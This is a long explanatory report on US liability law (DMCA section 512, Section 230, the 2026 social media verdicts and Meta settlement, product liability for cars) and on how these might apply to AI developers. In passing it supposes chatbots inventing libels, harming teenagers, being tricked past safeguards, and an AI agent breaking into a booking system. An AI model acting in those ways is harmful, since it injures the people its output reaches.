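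A critic could reply that the government is now rewarding something it called mandatory a month earlier. Companies might also report a careless breach mainly to avoid a fine. The recommendation apparently limits only what agencies do, so a company hacked by an AI agent could still sue. That limit seems sensible, though a developer may hesitate to report an incident if the victim's lawyers can later obtain the report.

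### Section 512 and AI on the six features

| Feature | Website with infringing uploads | Teenager harmed by a chatbot | Mass harm of the kind in the Illinois bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose act | The user's | The model's, in reply to the user | The model's, or a criminal's with its help |
| Kind of harm | Legal rights and income | Bodily | Bodily or to property |
| Organized victims | Yes | Barely | No |
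| Mostly lawful uses | Yes, for most sites | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to pay | Good for Google, poor for small sites | Good for large developers | Possibly poor even for large developers |
| Who acted first | Courts, then Congress | Both at once | Legislators |

The most important difference is probably how organized the victims are. Film studios and record labels helped negotiate section 512, so they could insist on a condition that was useful to them. Future victims of AI accidents don't know who they are and can't lobby, so developers may get protection in return for conditions that are easy to meet, as in the Illinois bill.

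The next Congress might bargain harder on their behalf. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. If a safe harbor passes, it is more likely to be a narrow one for companies that report incidents or follow a standard than a general protection from injury suits.

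## Section 230 and the suits that got around it

Two years before the DMCA, Congress gave websites a stronger protection with no conditions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks most suits against websites over what their users post. For more than two decades, people who sued over harm they suffered through a website usually lost before trial. Then plaintiffs began suing over how companies designed their apps. In 2026, plaintiffs using that approach won a jury verdict, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay US states up to $17.1 billion.

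### The penalty for moderating

Under American libel law, a newspaper that prints a libelous letter can be as liable as the person who wrote it, but a bookstore is liable for a libelous book only if it knew or should have known about the libel. In the early 1990s, it was unclear which rule applied to online services.

In 1991 a federal judge treated the online service CompuServe like a bookstore because it didn't review what people posted. Its rival Prodigy wanted to be suitable for families, so it screened messages for obscene words and let volunteers delete posts. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on a Prodigy message board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, had committed fraud. Stratton sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York trial judge ruled in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it had chosen to control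 what appeared on its boards.

Prodigy would have been safer if it had never deleted anything. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes Congress's worry that such rulings gave websites a "perverse incentive" not to moderate at all. Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment to reverse the Prodigy ruling. The House passed it 420–4 in August 1995, and it became law in February 1996.

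Section 230's key sentence, which is 26 words long, forbids courts to treat a website as "the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". A second provision protects websites that remove offensive material in good faith. Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so websites still needed the DMCA to protect them from copyright claims.

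### Zeran v. AOL

On April 25, 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ad. AOL removed the ad after he complained, but more ads appeared. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and some callers threatened to kill him.

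AOL couldn't tell Zeran who had posted the ads, so he sued AOL for negligence. His lawyers accepted that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL like a newspaper. They argued that AOL was still liable, as a bookstore would be, because Zeran had told it about the ads.

In November 1997 the Fourth Circuit appeals court ruled for AOL. It reasoned that a distributor who knows about a libel is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran's complaints. The court also worried that if complaints created liability, AOL would have to investigate each one quickly or delete the post, and deleting would nearly always be cheaper.

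Experience with copyright takedowns suggests the court was right to worry, since more than a quarter of the requests in one large sample were doubtful. But Congress chose a notice system for copyright a year after *Zeran*, and websites thrived under it. A similar system for libel might have helped Zeran without ruining AOL.

Other appeals courts followed *Zeran*. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, lists rulings that protected MySpace from a suit over a man's assault of a 13-year-old he had met through the site, Backpage from suits by victims of sex trafficking, and Facebook from claims that its recommendations had helped terrorists.

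### How the law helped websites grow

Suppose, with invented figures, that a review site earns one cent per review and one review in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. The expected legal cost is 50 cents per review, so the site loses money even if it wins every case. It would have to close, charge reviewers, or delete any review that made a business angry.

Section 230 made these suits much cheaper to defend, because judges could dismiss them before the two sides exchanged evidence. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, has estimated that an early dismissal costs a company $15,000 to $80,000, while a longer case can cost several hundred thousand dollars. In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon treat early dismissal as the law's main benefit.

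Some evidence suggests that the protection attracted investors. A 2019 report from the Copia Institute and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, found that American internet companies were about five times as likely as European ones to raise more than $10 million. But American startups in most industries raise money more easily than European ones, so the difference is only weak evidence that Section 230 helped.

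A 2018 change in the law provides better evidence that the threat of liability alone can make a website remove a lot of lawful speech. Congress removed some of Section 230's protection for claims about sex trafficking, and within days Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, including ordinary dating ads. A federal audit three years later found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal provision only once.

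### How the law weakened reasons to prevent harm

In 2017 Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr because his ex-boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home. His lawyer argued that the app was defective because Grindr claimed it couldn't stop the harassment. Herrick lost every appeal (Bond, 2026, *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era*). Grindr could have paid for ways to block an abuser who kept returning, but under Section 230 it owed Herrick nothing for failing to do so.

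Companies have other reasons to protect their users. Advertisers don't want to appear beside violent videos, and people leave sites that are full of abuse. These reasons are weaker when a harmful feature also keeps people on the app. At a federal trial in August 2026, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company had consistently put profits before safety. He explained that Meta earns nothing from people while they are off its apps (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

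Companies have also changed or shut down products after courts let suits against them proceed. The video chat site Omegle, which critics accused of enabling child sexual exploitation, shut down after settling a suit. Snapchat had a filter that showed how fast a user was moving, and removed it about a month after an appeals court let the parents of crash victims sue over it.

These examples don't show how much harm Section 230 caused overall, because nobody can observe the same internet without it. Both sides seem partly right. The protection was probably essential for small sites that host millions of posts, but it is hard to see why the web needed it for a speed filter.

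### Lemmon v. Snap

The Snapchat case began with a crash in Wisconsin in May 2017. Three young men died when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, left the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which let users add their current speed to a photo or video. Many users believed that Snapchat would reward them for a picture taken at over 100 miles per hour. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, Snapchat's maker, for negligent design.

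A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in May 2021. The parents blamed Snap for the filter's design, not for anything a user had posted, and their claim would have been the same if the young men had never sent the picture. Snap could also have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product by removing the filter, without reading or deleting any messages. The case settled in 2023, so no jury decided whether the filter caused the crash.

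The Ninth Circuit now asks whether a company could meet the duty it allegedly breached without monitoring what its users post. If a mother sues Instagram because a stranger's post told her daughter to starve herself, Section 230 blocks the claim, because Instagram's duty would be to find and remove such posts. A claim over an Instagram filter that made her daughter's face look thinner can proceed, because Instagram could remove the filter without monitoring posts.

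Many claims fall between these two. Plaintiffs call the endless feed on social media a design feature, but a critic could reply that the feed does harm only in combination with posts that people want to see.

In 2024, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a "Blackout Challenge" that its algorithm recommended to her. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, and Section 230 protects websites only from claims over other people's speech. Henson notes that this conflicts with rulings from other appeals courts, which treat recommending posts as a normal part of publishing them.

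### The verdicts of March 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies over their products' design. The first personal injury case to reach a jury was in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, whom the court called KGM, was a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She blamed the two platforms for her depression and distorted body image. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial.

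Her lawyers built the case around features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters. They also showed the jury internal Meta documents, one of which read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Meta and Google replied that her medical records described abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. But the jury only had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, so the companies could lose even if there were other causes.

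On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta is responsible for 70% of the total, or $4.2 million, and Google for the remaining $1.8 million.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for misleading consumers about how well it protected children from sexual predators. The state sued under consumer protection law, so it didn't have to prove that Instagram had caused a particular child's illness.

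Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the Los Angeles verdict in June. She reasoned that Section 230 doesn't address Meta's and Google's design choices and that she had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*), and Google said it would appeal too. A higher court could still reject the distinction between design and content.

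A second Los Angeles trial was due to start in November on the claims of two teenagers who blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled, and that Snap reached a deal during jury selection. The companies have kept the terms private.

Section 230 still defeats suits over other people's content. On the day of the Los Angeles verdict, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action over scam investment ads on Meta's platforms. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that Meta helped create the ads (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*).

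### The loss of a quick appeal

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing the federal suits against Meta in Oakland, California, had ruled that Section 230 blocked only some of the claims. Meta wanted to appeal before trial. Defendants normally have to wait until a case is over, but courts allow earlier appeals over some kinds of immunity, such as a government official's, because an appeal after trial would come too late to protect a right not to stand trial.

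On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 gives websites a defense to liability, not a right to avoid trial. The statute never mentions immunity from suit, and Congress has used those words in other laws when it meant to grant that immunity. Meta would have to go through the trial first and appeal if it lost.

Judges can still dismiss weak cases early, but a website can no longer count on a quick appeal if a judge wrongly refuses to do so. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services without Meta's money will remove users' speech to avoid the legal expense. Craigslist's reaction in 2018 makes this plausible, though the new ruling is a much smaller change.

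The ruling also strengthened the states' position. Their trial against Meta began eight days later, and Meta settled eight days after that.

### The Meta settlement

The states accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories agreed on August 26, 2026, to settle for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Florida and New Mexico joined neither. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

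Part of the deal depends on Meta's competitors. If teenagers could simply switch to an app without time limits, Meta would lose users and the teenagers would be no safer. Meta therefore accepted stricter limits, and agreed to pay more, if its rivals do the same. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) names those rivals as Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and gives figures that include Texas:

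| Term | Now | If rivals agree to similar terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | One hour per app |
| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Total payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limits. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists the other changes. Meta must stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to keep them scrolling. It must also check users' ages and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's data and staff, and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Most of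 these duties last ten years.

The guaranteed payment comes to roughly $1.3 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The design changes may cost Meta more, because teenagers who spend less time on Instagram see fewer ads.

The states got some changes that Section 230 might have stopped a court from ordering. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the law barred injured users' claims over the lack of default time limits and overnight blocks. Meta has now agreed to both. It had good reason to compromise, since consumer protection laws often set a penalty for each violation. One such law in California allows up to $2,500 per violation, so misleading a million teenagers could in theory cost $2.5 billion. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties at trial could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely.

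Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal with the 29 states in the federal case on the day they announced it. JURIST described her approval as pending, perhaps because it published before the hearing. States outside the federal case would presumably need judgments from their own courts.

The settlement is a consent judgment, meaning that a court approves it. Only the courts and the participating governments can enforce it, so a parent can't sue Meta for breaking its terms. But the deal doesn't end anyone else's suit. In June, about 3,300 addiction cases were pending in California's state courts and 2,400 in federal court, and those from families and schools can continue.

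### The tobacco model

The lawyers suing social media companies have borrowed from the campaign against cigarette makers. For about 40 years, tobacco companies won almost every suit that smokers brought, usually by arguing that smokers had chosen the risk. In the mid-1990s, leaked documents showed how much the companies had known about nicotine, and states began suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest companies for about $206 billion over 25 years, after the other four states had made their own deals.

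Both settlements required companies to pay money and change their conduct. Tobacco companies gave up billboards, cartoon characters and other advertising aimed at young people. Injured people kept the right to sue under both settlements.

The payments work differently, however. Tobacco companies pay indefinitely, and the amount depends on how many cigarettes they sell. They raised prices by about 45 cents a pack as soon as they settled, and higher prices discourage teenagers from smoking. Meta's payments don't rise when teenagers use Instagram more, and Instagram is free, so the deal depends on the design changes and the auditor to reduce harm.

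The tobacco deal also did more to protect the companies that joined it from competition. States passed laws that made cigarette companies outside the settlement put money aside for future claims, so they couldn't easily undercut the companies that had joined. Meta's rivals don't have to do anything unless they settle, lose in court or face a new law.

High school smoking fell from about 36% in 1997 to 16% in 2013. The tobacco settlement was only one cause, along with taxes, smoking bans and public campaigns. States spent most of the settlement money on things other than reducing smoking. The same could happen with Meta's payments, since California's legislature and governor will decide how to use much of the state's share.

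An AI developer could plausibly reach a similar deal, particularly now that states have begun suing OpenAI. The deal could require age checks, crisis protocols and an outside auditor without a court ever deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

### Text that a model writes

Section 230 protects a website only from claims over information that another "information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's developer seems to be at least partly responsible for the chatbot's output, because the developer trained the model that generated it.

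Suppose some text falsely accuses a restaurant owner of poisoning a customer. Whether Section 230 helps the company depends on where the accusation came from:

| What happened | Source of the accusation | Protection under Section 230 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A diner posts it on a review site | The diner | Yes, for the site |
| A chatbot quotes the diner's post word for word | The diner | Probably, for the developer |
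| A chatbot summarizes honest reviews and makes up the poisoning | The model | Probably none |
| A user asks a chatbot to write the accusation, then posts it | The user and the model | Yes for the site, unclear for the developer |

Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't cover what ChatGPT writes. *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes his view that the law protects a company only if it didn't contribute to creating the content. A lawmaker's opinion decades later doesn't bind a court, but Cox's matches the text of the statute.

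One of developers' three counterarguments is that they can't predict each answer, so the model could count as a separate provider. But then the restaurant owner might have nobody to sue, since a model has no money and can't be a defendant. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out this gap.

Developers could also argue that a model only rearranges what other people wrote, much as a search engine shows excerpts from websites. This argument is stronger for a chatbot that quotes a page than for one that invents a crime. The law professor Jess Miers, whom Brown also quotes, rejects the comparison because chatbots reflect choices their developers made.

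The most convincing counterargument is that users sometimes cause the problem deliberately. If someone spends an hour tricking a chatbot into writing a libel, it seems unfair to blame only the developer. Miers thinks it is hard to justify liability when a user got around a developer's reasonable safeguards. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, suggests that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. But a co-creator is still responsible "in part", so the wording of Section 230 probably doesn't protect the developer. Ordinary negligence law could still excuse a developer who was careful.

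No US court seems to have directly decided whether Section 230 protects text that an AI generates. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it doesn't, but the Court didn't rule on the point. In 2025 OpenAI won a libel case in Georgia on grounds other than Section 230.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to deny generative AI all Section 230 protection, but it didn't pass. Brown objects that a blanket rule would scare off smaller companies and stop courts from distinguishing between cases. The rule would matter most where a chatbot quotes someone else or a user has manipulated the chatbot, because Section 230 probably doesn't protect developers in simpler cases.

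Section 230 immunity is hardly an issue for AI agents. If an agent breaks into a company's booking system and the company sues, its complaint is about the break-in, not about anything the developer published.

### Protection that came before the harm

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when about 40 million people worldwide used the internet. Facebook launched eight years later, and Instagram fourteen. The members who voted for the law were thinking about message boards, and they couldn't have weighed the risks of an app that a six-year-old might use for hours a day.

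The protection made those risks harder to discover, because a company doesn't have to hand over its internal documents when a judge dismisses a case early. The states began investigating Meta after newspapers, the Wall Street Journal first, reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. Much of the damaging evidence at the Los Angeles trial also came from documents. If more cases had survived in the 2000s, parents and lawmakers might have seen such evidence years earlier.

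*Lemmon* came 25 years after the statute, and the Los Angeles verdict came 30 years after it. Congress narrowed the law significantly only once, in 2018. By the time the harms were obvious, the companies it protected were among the richest in the world and could lobby against changes. It was mostly courts, not Congress, that exposed these companies to liability, and they could do so only by finding claims that the statute didn't cover.

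An early immunity for AI could last as long as Section 230 has. A statute meant to give developers temporary room to grow should therefore include an end date, so that Congress has to vote again once it knows more. The White House's proposal to protect developers from liability for users' crimes would carry the same risk if Congress passed it without an end date.

Congress is less likely to pass broad immunity this time. In 1995 lawmakers were reacting to a ruling that punished a company for trying to protect families, and hardly anyone had a reason to vote no. AI developers would be asking for immunity after parents have testified about their children's deaths, and Republicans and Democrats have both proposed bills that would make it easier to sue.

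### Section 230 and AI on the six features

| Feature | Website sued over a user's post | Instagram sued over its design | Teenager harmed by a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose act | The user's | Meta's | The model's, in reply to the user |
| Kind of harm | Mostly reputation, sometimes bodily | Mostly mental health | Bodily |
| Organized victims | No | Yes, through mass litigation and state attorneys general | Barely |
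| Mostly lawful uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to pay | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Good | Good for large developers |
| Who acted first | A trial court, then Congress | Courts | Both at once |

The teenager's case is much closer to the suits over Instagram's design than to the suits that Section 230 blocked. It may even be easier in one respect, because the developer's model wrote the messages and her family doesn't have to separate the product's design from strangers' posts. Her family still has to prove that the messages contributed to her death, but the Los Angeles verdict suggests that a jury may accept this even when a teenager had other serious problems.

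## Cars and the growth of product liability

The lawyers who beat Meta in Los Angeles argued that Instagram was badly designed, and American judges developed much of the law behind that argument in lawsuits over cars. In 1900, someone hurt by a defective product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. By 1981, a burned passenger could collect millions of dollars from a carmaker he had never dealt with. But drivers and their insurers still pay for most crashes, and federal regulators probably did more than lawsuits to make cars safer.

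### MacPherson's wheel

In the 1842 English case *Winterbottom v. Wright*, a mail coach driver was injured when his coach broke down, and he sued the man responsible for repairing it. The court held that the man owed the driver nothing because his contract was with the Postmaster General. Lawyers call this requirement of a direct contract *privity*. American courts applied it to manufacturers too, with exceptions for poisons and other obviously dangerous goods. Because carmakers sold to dealers, a motorist usually couldn't sue them for carelessness.

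Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York. He was driving it at eight miles per hour when a wheel made of bad wood crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had not tested the wheel, which came from a supplier that had sent it 80,000 others without a known problem. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, ruled for MacPherson, holding that a company owes reasonable care to people other than the buyer if it knows they will use its product and the product is likely to injure people if carelessly built. The old rule limited Buick's duty to the dealer, even though, as Cardozo noted, the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car.

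A textbook quoted in *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) says Cardozo "substantially abolished" privity in negligence cases. His ruling in *MacPherson v. Buick* also meant that Buick couldn't simply trust a reputable wheel supplier. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model might similarly have to test the model first. Cardozo left open whether the wheel's maker was also liable, and later courts decided that suppliers of defective parts can be.

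### From warranties to strict liability

After *MacPherson*, injured people still had to prove that the maker had been careless, which was difficult when the evidence was in the maker's factory or had been destroyed in the crash. In 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth. Ten days later, something went wrong with the steering while his wife Helen was driving, and she hit a wall. The car was too badly damaged to show what had failed, and the trial judge dismissed her negligence claim.

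She could still argue breach of an implied warranty, the seller's unwritten promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. But the fine print of the purchase contract swapped that promise for an offer to replace defective parts within 90 days or 4,000 miles. Other big American carmakers used the same form, so buyers couldn't shop around for better terms. New Jersey Courts describes the warranties of the period as narrow, strictly worded and non-negotiable.

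In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the Henningsens in an opinion by Justice Francis. According to Odgers in *Sales*, the two main holdings were that the disclaimer was invalid and that the implied warranty covered the buyer's family and anyone else using the car with his consent. Carmakers could no longer use a sales contract to escape liability for injuries. Software makers still rely heavily on contract terms to avoid liability. Other courts quickly took up the ruling. By February 1967 references to it filled 26 column inches of a standard index of cases, according to *Strict Products Liability and the Automobile Industry* (1968).

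The next big step came from an accident with a power tool. William Greenman's wife gave him a combined saw, drill and lathe for Christmas in 1955. Weak screws later let a piece of wood fly out of the lathe and hit him in the forehead. The manufacturer argued that Greenman had waited too long, more than ten months, to report a breach of warranty. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, replied that such deadlines suit merchants, not injured consumers who have never dealt with the manufacturer. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect injures someone. He reasoned that the manufacturer should bear the cost because the injured are "powerless to protect themselves".

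The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, endorsed a similar rule in 1965, and most states adopted it within about a decade. In 1969 the California Supreme Court extended it to bystanders, in this case people in an oncoming car, in *Elmore v. American Motors*. The court thought bystanders needed at least as much protection as buyers, who can choose and inspect a car. People hurt by an AI agent that someone else chose to use can make the same argument.

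### Crashes that the carmaker didn't cause

Carmakers could still say that most injuries came from bad driving. In a head-on collision, the steering column of Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair moved backwards and hit him in the head. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit noted in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968) that the alleged defect did not cause the crash. Larsen claimed that the design had made his injuries worse.

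Two years earlier, another federal appeals court had ruled for General Motors in *Evans v. General Motors* because it thought collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in *Larsen*, reasoning that collisions are a predictable result of driving, so carmakers have to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. Other courts then had to choose between the two rulings, as a Nebraska case quoted in vLex's *Friedrich v. Anderson* shows. Most chose *Larsen*, and the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned it in 1977.

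*Larsen* doesn't require a crash-proof car. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled for Volkswagen in a case about its microbus, which had little in front of the passengers to absorb a collision. The court observed that drivers had found "just about every conceivable way of wrecking an automobile" (quoted on CounselStack), so carmakers had to prevent only risks that were unreasonable given the vehicle's purpose and price.

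*Larsen* may be the most useful car case for people harmed by AI. A developer can argue that a teenager was already suicidal before she opened its chatbot, or that a criminal had already decided to attack. Under *Larsen*, the claim can still proceed if the developer could have foreseen the situation and the product's design made the harm worse. The plaintiff still has to show how much worse, which is harder to do for a chatbot conversation than for the steering column in *Larsen*.

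### The Pinto

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured, and the fire killed the driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank could fail at about 20 miles per hour. Jurors heard that changes costing $15.30 per car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

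In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). By then Ford had recalled about 1.5 million cars. Carmakers learned that they could owe punitive damages on top of compensation if they knowingly left a serious danger in place to save money.

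The Ford Pinto case is famous for a memo in which Ford supposedly valued its customers' lives at $200,000 each. In a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, the law professor Gary Schwartz explained that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, that it was about rollovers, not rear-end crashes, and that the jury never saw it. He also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for a small car, though it did worse than average in rear-end fires.

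Schwartz saw a real problem behind the myth. Engineers have to weigh safety against cost, but jurors are often furious when they see the calculation in writing, so a company might avoid writing it down. AI developers face a similar temptation with safety tests, since a test that finds a danger could become a plaintiff's best evidence.

### The return to reasonable care

Strict liability is much harder to apply to a car's design than to a manufacturing defect. Every car could be safer if it were slower, heavier or more expensive, so a court needs a way to decide how safe the design must be.

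Most courts decide whether a design is defective by comparing the costs and benefits of a safer alternative. Suppose, with invented figures, that better brakes would add $50 to the cost of each of a million cars and prevent ten deaths, and that regulators value preventing a death at $10 million. The brakes would cost $50 million and provide $100 million in benefits, so leaving them out would be a design defect. If they added $200 per car, they would cost $200 million, and leaving them out would not be a defect. A carmaker that took reasonable care would make the same calculation, so "strict" liability for a design is close to negligence.

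California tried to keep its rule stricter on manufacturers. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. She can also win by showing that the design caused her injury, unless the manufacturer then proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But in 1998 the American Law Institute recommended generally requiring plaintiffs to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and many states require something similar.

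A family suing over a chatbot would therefore often need an expert to describe a safer model that the developer could have built at the time. Such an expert could cost more than many families can afford. The easiest evidence might be a competitor's model that already handled the same conversation better.

### Who pays for an ordinary crash

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated a sample of crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned the "critical reason", the last failure before the crash, to drivers in 94% of cases and to vehicles in about 2%. These figures help explain why an injured person usually claims against a driver, though they don't measure legal fault and they leave out designs, like Larsen's steering column, that worsen injuries without causing the crash.

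Many drivers couldn't pay for a serious injury they caused. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and nearly every state now requires it. The required amount is often only about $25,000 per injured person, which may not cover a week in the hospital. For the rest, victims rely on their own insurance, sue someone richer, or go uncompensated.

NHTSA estimated the economic cost of crashes in 2019 at $340 billion, and private insurers pay about half of such costs. American insurers collect well over $100 billion a year for liability coverage on personal cars, but only a few billion for product liability across all industries. The comparison is rough because large carmakers cover much of their own risk, but carmakers clearly pay a small share of crash costs.

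*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) argues that general rules such as tort law can handle new technology and that legislatures usually do harm by rushing to add special ones. *MacPherson* and *Larsen* partly support this, because in both cases courts adapted negligence law to cars without a new statute. But judges couldn't have made every driver buy insurance, and that requirement probably gets more crash victims paid than product liability does.

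### Federal standards and preemption

Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life and had to apologize at a Senate hearing. In 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it. The Act let federal officials require safety equipment, and they soon required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Carmakers also had to tell owners about safety defects and, from 1974, fix them for free.

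Recalls work only if owners bring their cars in, and often a quarter or more of them don't. An AI developer that hasn't released its model's weights can fix the model for every user at once, which makes it harder to excuse leaving a known defect unfixed.

The 1966 act forbade states to set their own standards on anything a federal standard covered. It also stated that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. It took decades to work out how the two provisions fit together.

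Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord without a driver's airbag. The federal standard let carmakers choose between airbags and other devices that protect people automatically, such as self-fastening belts. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that her suit could not go ahead. Regulators had wanted a mix of devices, and a state duty to install airbags would have interfered with that plan.

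Thanh Williamson died in a Mazda minivan whose middle-row aisle seat had only a lap belt. Federal rules let Mazda choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for that seat. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), all eight justices who took part let her family sue, because regulators had no important reason to preserve that choice. They had allowed lap belts mainly because they thought shoulder belts weren't worth the cost in that seat.

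An AI developer that follows a federal safety standard could therefore still face injury suits, depending on why officials wrote the standard as they did. If Congress preempts state AI laws, it could avoid years of litigation by stating which private claims survive.

### What made cars safer

Driving has become about 95% less deadly per mile over the past century:

| Year | US road deaths per 100 million miles driven |
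| --- | --- |
| 1921 | 24.1 |
| 1940 | 10.9 |
| 1960 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 1.2 |

Much of the decline in traffic deaths per mile driven came before *Greenman* and the 1966 act, as roads, medical care and drivers improved. The rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s and began falling again after 1966. Strict liability, federal standards and public interest in safety all grew around the same time, so we can't tell from the timing alone which mattered most.

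In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to isolate the effect of regulation. He used data from before the 1966 act to predict what death rates would have been without it, and found that actual rates were no lower. Fewer people in cars were dying, but more pedestrians were, which he attributed to drivers taking more risks because they felt safer. Later studies with more data, such as one by Robert Crandall and John Graham in 1984, found some of this effect but concluded that regulation still saved many lives on net.

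In 2015, NHTSA's Charles Kahane instead compared deaths in cars built shortly before and after each safety technology arrived, then added up the results. He estimated that the technologies had saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. His estimate includes equipment that carmakers installed voluntarily, and it doesn't show why they installed it.

In a set of case studies published in 1991, Graham found little evidence that the growth of product liability had been necessary for the improvements. Consumer demand, regulation and engineers' professional standards would probably have been enough, though liability seems to have sped up some changes. Case studies depend heavily on the author's judgment, but a statistical test is difficult. Carmakers sell nearly the same cars in every state, so researchers can't easily compare states with strict and lenient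 product liability.

Drivers are easier to study because the rules they face do differ by state. In a 2004 article, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws, which limit suits against careless drivers, raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

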